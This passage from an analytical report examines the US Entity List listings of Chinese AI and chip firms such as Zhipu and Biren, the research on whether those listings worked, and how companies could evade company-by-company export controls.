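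BIS did not explain why it left footnote 4 off Zhipu's listing. The reason may be that Zhipu has no chips of its own for a foundry to make, although BIS had applied the footnote to SenseTime and 4Paradigm, which are also known for software. Officials may have thought the footnote would add little because the country-wide controls were stricter by 2025.

Advanced AI chips are the most important purchase for a company that trains AI models, and the country-wide controls already restricted them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that since November 2023 suppliers have also needed a licence to send these chips to any company headquartered in China, even if it takes delivery elsewhere. Zhipu therefore could not escape the controls by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. The table shows what the listing changed for three kinds of goods.

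| Goods for Zhipu | Licence needed before the listing? | Licence needed after it? | If Zhipu had footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips above the country-wide limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary servers and parts shipped from the US | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Slower chips made in Taiwan with American equipment and sold from there | Usually no | Usually no | Yes |

The listing's immediate effect was mainly to restrict Zhipu's access to ordinary American equipment and to commercial software and technology, which are also subject to the EAR. Published research and open-source software generally are not, so Zhipu's engineers could still use much of what American AI researchers release. The listing controlled the supply of goods to Zhipu, so it did not prevent the company from selling its models. It also did not clearly stop Zhipu from renting time on chips owned by others.

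At first, the listing made little difference to Zhipu's supply of advanced chips, because almost every Chinese company faced the same refusal. It became more important a year later, when the US relaxed the country-wide controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. To qualify, the exporter must confirm that no one subject to section 744.11 of the regulations, the section cited in Zhipu's entries, is a party to the sale or will get remote access to the chips. An unlisted Chinese AI developer may therefore be able to buy an H200, or rent one in a Chinese data centre that imported it on these terms. Zhipu can do neither under this policy, which puts it at a disadvantage to its Chinese competitors.

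### The evidence, and Zhipu's reply

BIS named no military customer, contract or weapons project, and did not identify the research it said Zhipu was integrating or the systems receiving it. It was more specific about the eleventh company in the same rule, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, which it said was helping to develop lithography, the technique that prints circuits onto silicon, for factories that would make advanced chips for military use.

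Zhipu's links to the Chinese state are easier to find than any to the armed forces. Zhipu says it developed from research at Tsinghua University, a leading state university in Beijing. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) refers to its "closeness to the Chinese government". Its investors have included the private technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail. None of this shows that Zhipu worked for the military. A state university may well do military research, but a company that began there does not necessarily take part in it.

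BIS said that Zhipu actually advances military modernisation, whereas it had said only that chips like those of Biren and Moore Threads could help to develop weapons. Outsiders cannot check the claim about Zhipu. The rule also does not mention American goods, although Estevez had told Congress that he liked to see that a company received them before he listed it. The intelligence behind the listing may be good, but the published case is the weakest of those against the AI firms he listed, because with Biren a reader could at least confirm that the company made the chips in question.

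Zhipu replied the same day that the decision "lacks factual basis" and that the company strongly opposed it. In the statement, which Geopolitechs reproduces in full, Zhipu describes its models and its services for businesses and consumers. It does not specifically deny having worked for the Chinese military, so the statement does not settle that question either.

Zhipu also said the listing would "not materially affect our business", because it had all the core technology for large models. That argument is only partly convincing, since Zhipu can write its own models and still need chips that it cannot make. Zhipu did not mention that the country-wide controls had already cut off the best American chips, which made its prediction plausible in January 2025. MLex expected the listing to hurt Zhipu by weakening business confidence and international cooperation. Zhipu did have international cooperation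 to lose. In May 2024 it had become the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI developers from several continents adopted at a summit in Seoul.

### "Shape behavior"

The rule that added Zhipu to the Entity List also removed three Indian nuclear organisations: Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center. Estevez presented the two steps as a pair in BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), where he called the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior". He said there were consequences for supporting China's military modernisation and incentives for working with the United States.

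In 2022 he had said that changing China's behaviour was not his job. The two remarks can be reconciled. Refusing to sell chips to China limits what its government can do, whatever it decides, whereas the threat of a listing might influence a company or a friendly country. Estevez may also have been making the best of an announcement that combined two unrelated decisions.

The Indian removals rewarded India for its relationship with Washington. BIS said it wanted closer cooperation on energy and critical minerals, following a commitment between the two countries' leaders. It did not claim that the three organisations had changed their behaviour, and it kept the Indian reactors that are not under international safeguards, along with India's enrichment and reprocessing plants, on the Entity List. A better example of removal following changed behaviour is that of Chinese organisations from the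 Unverified List in December 2022, after Beijing had let American officials carry out their checks.

Deterrence also works only if companies know what to avoid. Other chip designers could learn from the Sophgo listing that supplying Huawei can get them listed. A Chinese AI developer reading the stated reason for Zhipu's listing would learn only that advanced AI research can be grounds for listing, and it is unlikely to give up that research. To get off the list, Zhipu would need a unanimous vote of the End-User Review Committee, and BIS has not said what the company would have to stop doing.

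## What happened to the listed firms, and the dispute over whether the listings worked

Biren Technology sold very little before BIS listed it in October 2023. In 2025 its annual sales passed a billion yuan, but it reported an operating loss of 1.04 billion yuan. Most of its total loss of 16.5 billion yuan that year was an accounting charge for investors' rights to sell back their shares. Those rights ended when Biren floated in Hong Kong in January 2026. The adjusted losses in the table exclude that charge, share-based pay and the costs of the flotation.

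| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Adjusted loss (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.5 | 1,038 |
| 2023 | 62 | 1,051 |
| 2024 | 337 | 767 |
| 2025 | 1,035 | 874 |
| First half of 2026 | 1,236 | 337 |

The last row comes from Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, which reports revenue growth of 1,998% from the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was only 59 million yuan, and nearly all of the 2025 sales came in the second half. Revenue rose by about 27% from the second half of 2025.

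Biren gives few details about its suppliers. The chairman's report for 2025 calls supply chain safety strategically important and describes the company's mission as making chips that are designed, manufactured and used in China, but it does not name a foundry. In the 2026 results Biren says it has secured "ample capacity", without saying whose. Its balance sheet shows that by June 2026 it had paid 1.53 billion yuan in advance for goods and services, more than three times the amount six months earlier and more than its revenue for the half-year. It also held 1.21 billion yuan of inventory. A company that pays so much in advance is probably short of manufacturing capacity rather than customers. One would expect such a shortage at a designer that cannot use TSMC, but Biren attributes the pressure to tight supply worldwide, which also affects firms that are not on the Entity List.

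Biren's customers include internet companies, telecoms operators and national computing centres. One cluster of its chips near Beijing serves the aerospace industry, among others. BIS had justified the listing by the possible uses of advanced chips. Aerospace work is close to the uses BIS had in mind, although the work may be entirely civilian.

Moore Threads has almost stopped losing money. Its revenue rose 147% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), and the financial news site Bamboo Works puts its net loss at 11.56 million yuan.

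Zhipu went public in January 2026 and sold another $4 billion of shares in July. Biren says its software supported Zhipu's GLM-5 models on the day they came out, so one Entity List company's models can run on another's chips. But Biren does not say that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on its chips, and training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

### Did the listings add anything to the country-wide controls?

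These results don't establish that the listings failed, because they show only how the firms did after BIS listed them, not how they would have done otherwise. The country-wide controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, which left Chinese buyers looking for replacements just as demand for AI was surging. Biren could therefore have grown quickly while still selling much less than it would have with access to TSMC.

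MetaX and Enflame, two Chinese designers of AI processors that BIS left out of the October 2023 listing, offer a rough comparison. Global Times reports that in the first quarter of 2026 MetaX's revenue rose by 75% and Enflame's by 1,475%. Moore Threads' growth over the half-year falls between the two. Because the firms had such different starting points, their growth rates cannot isolate the effect of a listing, but they suggest that the whole industry was benefiting from the same demand.

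Share prices are no better as evidence. According to Bamboo Works, Biren's shares closed at HK$38.98, about twice their flotation price, after the company told investors to expect better results. Moore Threads was trading at 75 times its expected 2026 sales and Biren at 37 times. Bamboo Works attributes the difference to the scarcity of such companies on mainland exchanges. Investors may also value these firms more highly because US controls have removed some of their competition in China, in which case a high share price reflects the controls' effect on Nvidia as well as on Biren.

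Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, tried to estimate what would have happened without a listing. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the US government. Using company accounts from 2012 to 2024, they compared the change in listed Chinese firms after their listing with the change over the same years in similar firms that BIS had not listed, or had not listed yet. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the gap between them is the effect of the listing.

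They found that, on average over the five years after a listing, revenue was 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, total assets were 36% lower and employment was 33% lower. The revenue shortfall grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. Solvency did not change significantly, so the firms were smaller but not obviously more likely to go bankrupt. If the 58% applied to Biren, its 2025 revenue would have been about 2.5 billion yuan without the listing, instead of 1.03 billion. That is only an illustration, but it shows that a firm can grow fast and still have much less revenue than it would have had without the listing.

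There are good reasons not to apply the study's average to Biren. The study covered only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, which were 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. Inspur, Biren, Moore Threads, Sophgo and Zhipu were all listed too late to be included, and the study also left out the period that matters most for them. The firms with five years of results had been listed before 2020, when their unlisted competitors could still buy the best American chips and order advanced chips from TSMC. Since October 2022, Biren's unlisted competitors in China have faced many of the same restrictions, so its listing probably put it at less of a disadvantage.

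The sample also leaves out firms that stopped publishing accounts. If some of these closed because of their listing, the damage is greater than the estimate.

A listing restricts what a firm can buy, but Albertson and colleagues suggest three ways it could also reduce sales: the firm's products may get worse, customers may avoid it as a risk, or it may be unable to fill its orders. Customer avoidance hardly fits Biren, whose customers have few foreign alternatives, but an inability to fill orders fits its large advance payments.

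Estevez himself gives most of the credit to measures other than the listings. The law firm Covington, where he now works, reproduces comments he made to the trade publication Inside U.S. Trade in January 2026. He said that Chinese chipmakers were "a couple of generations behind cutting-edge" and that controls on chipmaking tools had held them back. Those controls apply to chip factories, which Biren does not have.

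The tool controls and the listings of designers reinforce each other. Footnote 4 closes the foreign foundries to Biren, so it has to compete for capacity at Chinese foundries, and the tool controls limit how many advanced chips those foundries can make. Biren could have moved its production to China with little difficulty without the tool controls, and if footnote 4 did not apply, it could have kept ordering its slower chips from TSMC and left the scarce Chinese capacity to others.

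The added effect of a listing therefore depends on the other rules, which have changed several times. The foundry rule of January 2025 made it harder for unlisted Chinese designers to use TSMC too, which narrowed the gap between them and Biren, a listed firm. A year later, the gap between listed and unlisted AI developers widened because the relaxed policy on Nvidia's H200 excluded listed firms such as Zhipu.

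### Did they slow Chinese chipmaking or speed up the replacement of foreign suppliers?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese firms a reason to buy from each other. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes this view in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. It accepts that the controls limit China's access to advanced technology in the short term, but argues that they are also "inadvertently catalyzing" a more united and ambitious effort to do without foreign chips.

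Chinese critics made a similar case in December 2024, after BIS under Estevez listed about 140 more Chinese chip companies, many of them equipment makers. A commentary in Caixin Global (2024) argued that the curbs could backfire and noted that China's share of the world's chip supply had grown despite them. That share includes the older kinds of chip that Estevez had said he did not mind China making, so it is weak evidence about advanced chips.

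The toolmaker Naura said its new listing would not materially affect its business, and Empyrean, which makes chip design software and was also newly listed, called the impact manageable (Caixin Global, 2024). Companies have a reason to reassure their investors, as Zhipu did a month later. Empyrean's plan to speed up the development of Chinese design tools is better evidence for the critics, because it describes what the company intends to do in response.

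In 2022 Estevez accepted that a control was pointless if the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. In January 2026 he told Inside U.S. Trade that access to computing power was still one of China's main constraints, which suggests that it had not found enough elsewhere. He said that selling China advanced American chips would help it narrow the gap in AI. He also said that China would prefer to make its own advanced chips. If so, China would have tried to replace foreign suppliers even without the listings, and critics can blame the listings only for speeding up the effort.

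The best evidence on suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The study combined the Entity List and two other BIS lists with a database of supplier relationships, and followed both sides of each relationship for three years before and after a Chinese firm was added. The Chinese firms lost American suppliers but found new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Foreign companies already selling to them earned more afterwards, especially those in countries allied with the US.

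This supports the critics on the direction of the change, but the study measures the number of suppliers, not their quality. A designer that replaces TSMC with a less advanced Chinese foundry has the same number of suppliers as before. Most of the listings in the study also lacked footnote 4, which makes it much harder to turn to suppliers in allied countries. The supplier data end in September 2023, just before BIS listed Biren and Moore Threads.

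If listings push firms to develop their own technology, their research should increase. Studies disagree on whether it does:

- Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, compared companies on China's mainland stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. They found that a listing significantly increased patent applications and spending on research.
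- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones between 2015 and 2022. They found no increase in research spending.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a US rule of 2007 that restricted particular goods for military use in China. Affected firms raised research spending by 49% and patenting by 41%.

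The third study has the largest effects, but it is about goods rather than named firms, and a company that loses one component may respond differently from one that loses access to almost everything American. Patents are also a doubtful measure, because a firm can file many patents while working out how to copy a part it used to buy. Copying the part makes the firm more independent without making its chips faster.

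On the separate question of the cost to American companies, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, warns in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that lost sales in China leave US chipmakers with less money for research. ITIF modelled what would happen if they lost all, half or a quarter of their Chinese revenue, along with a further case based on the Entity List. The percentages are assumptions, so the model does not measure how much revenue the companies have actually lost.

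Crosignani and colleagues found that an American supplier's share price fell by about 2.5% more than expected in the weeks after one of its Chinese customers was added to a BIS list. The loss in market value was $857 million for the average supplier, or $130 billion for all 156 in the sample. Suppliers' revenue later fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, but their capital investment did not fall significantly. The share price figures cover events from 2010 to 2022 on all three lists, including the much larger case of Huawei. Biren had revenue of only half a million yuan in 2022, so it is unlikely to have been an important customer for any supplier.

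The two sides disagree partly because Estevez is concerned with how much advanced computing power China has now, while his critics are concerned with how dependent it will be on American suppliers later. Biren's results give some support to both. The company is selling Chinese AI processors in volume, as the critics would expect, but it is also tying up more than a billion yuan to secure enough manufacturing.

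### Can a firm evade a list of names?

BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. During those two years, a supplier could sell ordinary servers or parts to a separately incorporated Inspur subsidiary without a licence, unless the supplier knew the goods were going to the listed parent or another rule applied.

CEPA, a think tank on European and American policy, describes an even simpler way around the list. Because entries are tied to addresses, a company can move restricted technology from a listed chip factory to an unlisted one on the same site. CEPA also notes that Congress had not increased BIS's budget since 2010, although it had given the agency more to do.

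Suppliers sometimes do more than the list requires. Crosignani and colleagues found that after one Chinese customer was listed, American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not listed, and they took on 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to listed firms or be listed next. A new front company would therefore have had some trouble finding an American supplier even before it was listed.

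Evasion also makes it harder to measure whether listings work. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see whether listed firms set up new companies to evade the restrictions. If a listed firm moved half of its business to a new, unlisted company, its own revenue could fall by half while the group's total revenue stayed the same. Some of the 58% fall in revenue might therefore reflect successful evasion.

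The affiliates rule of September 2025 covered subsidiaries like Inspur's by extending listings to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. According to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the rule counted indirect stakes and added together those of different listed organisations. If one listed firm owned 30% of a company and another owned 25%, the company would be covered. The Wire China (2025) reported that the rule extended the list to more than 20,000 additional companies. A firm could still have escaped by selling enough shares to bring the total below 50%.

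The rule was in force for about six weeks before the US suspended it as part of a trade deal with China. BIS prolonged the suspension in November 2026. The same week, China extended its own suspension of trade and investment bans on certain American companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The matching dates suggest that both governments are using these measures to bargain. Until the US suspension ends in January 2027, BIS again has to name each subsidiary, and companies have had more than a year's notice to rearrange their ownership.

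Chinese companies can also get around a listing by renting American chips in data centres abroad, which lets them use the chips without importing them. In November 2026 the US restricted this with a rule that does not depend on the Entity List. BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop firms using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule.

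Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in those countries, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. The threshold is a total computing score of 12 million, measured on the same kind of scale as the limits for individual chips and equal to about 730 chips as fast as Biren's original BR100. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as one.

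This rule covers Zhipu because it is based in Beijing, and it also covers Zhipu's unlisted Chinese competitors. A company can't avoid the rule by changing its name or creating a subsidiary, so the rule is harder to evade than a listing. But a customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, and the rule depends on what the supplier knows. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
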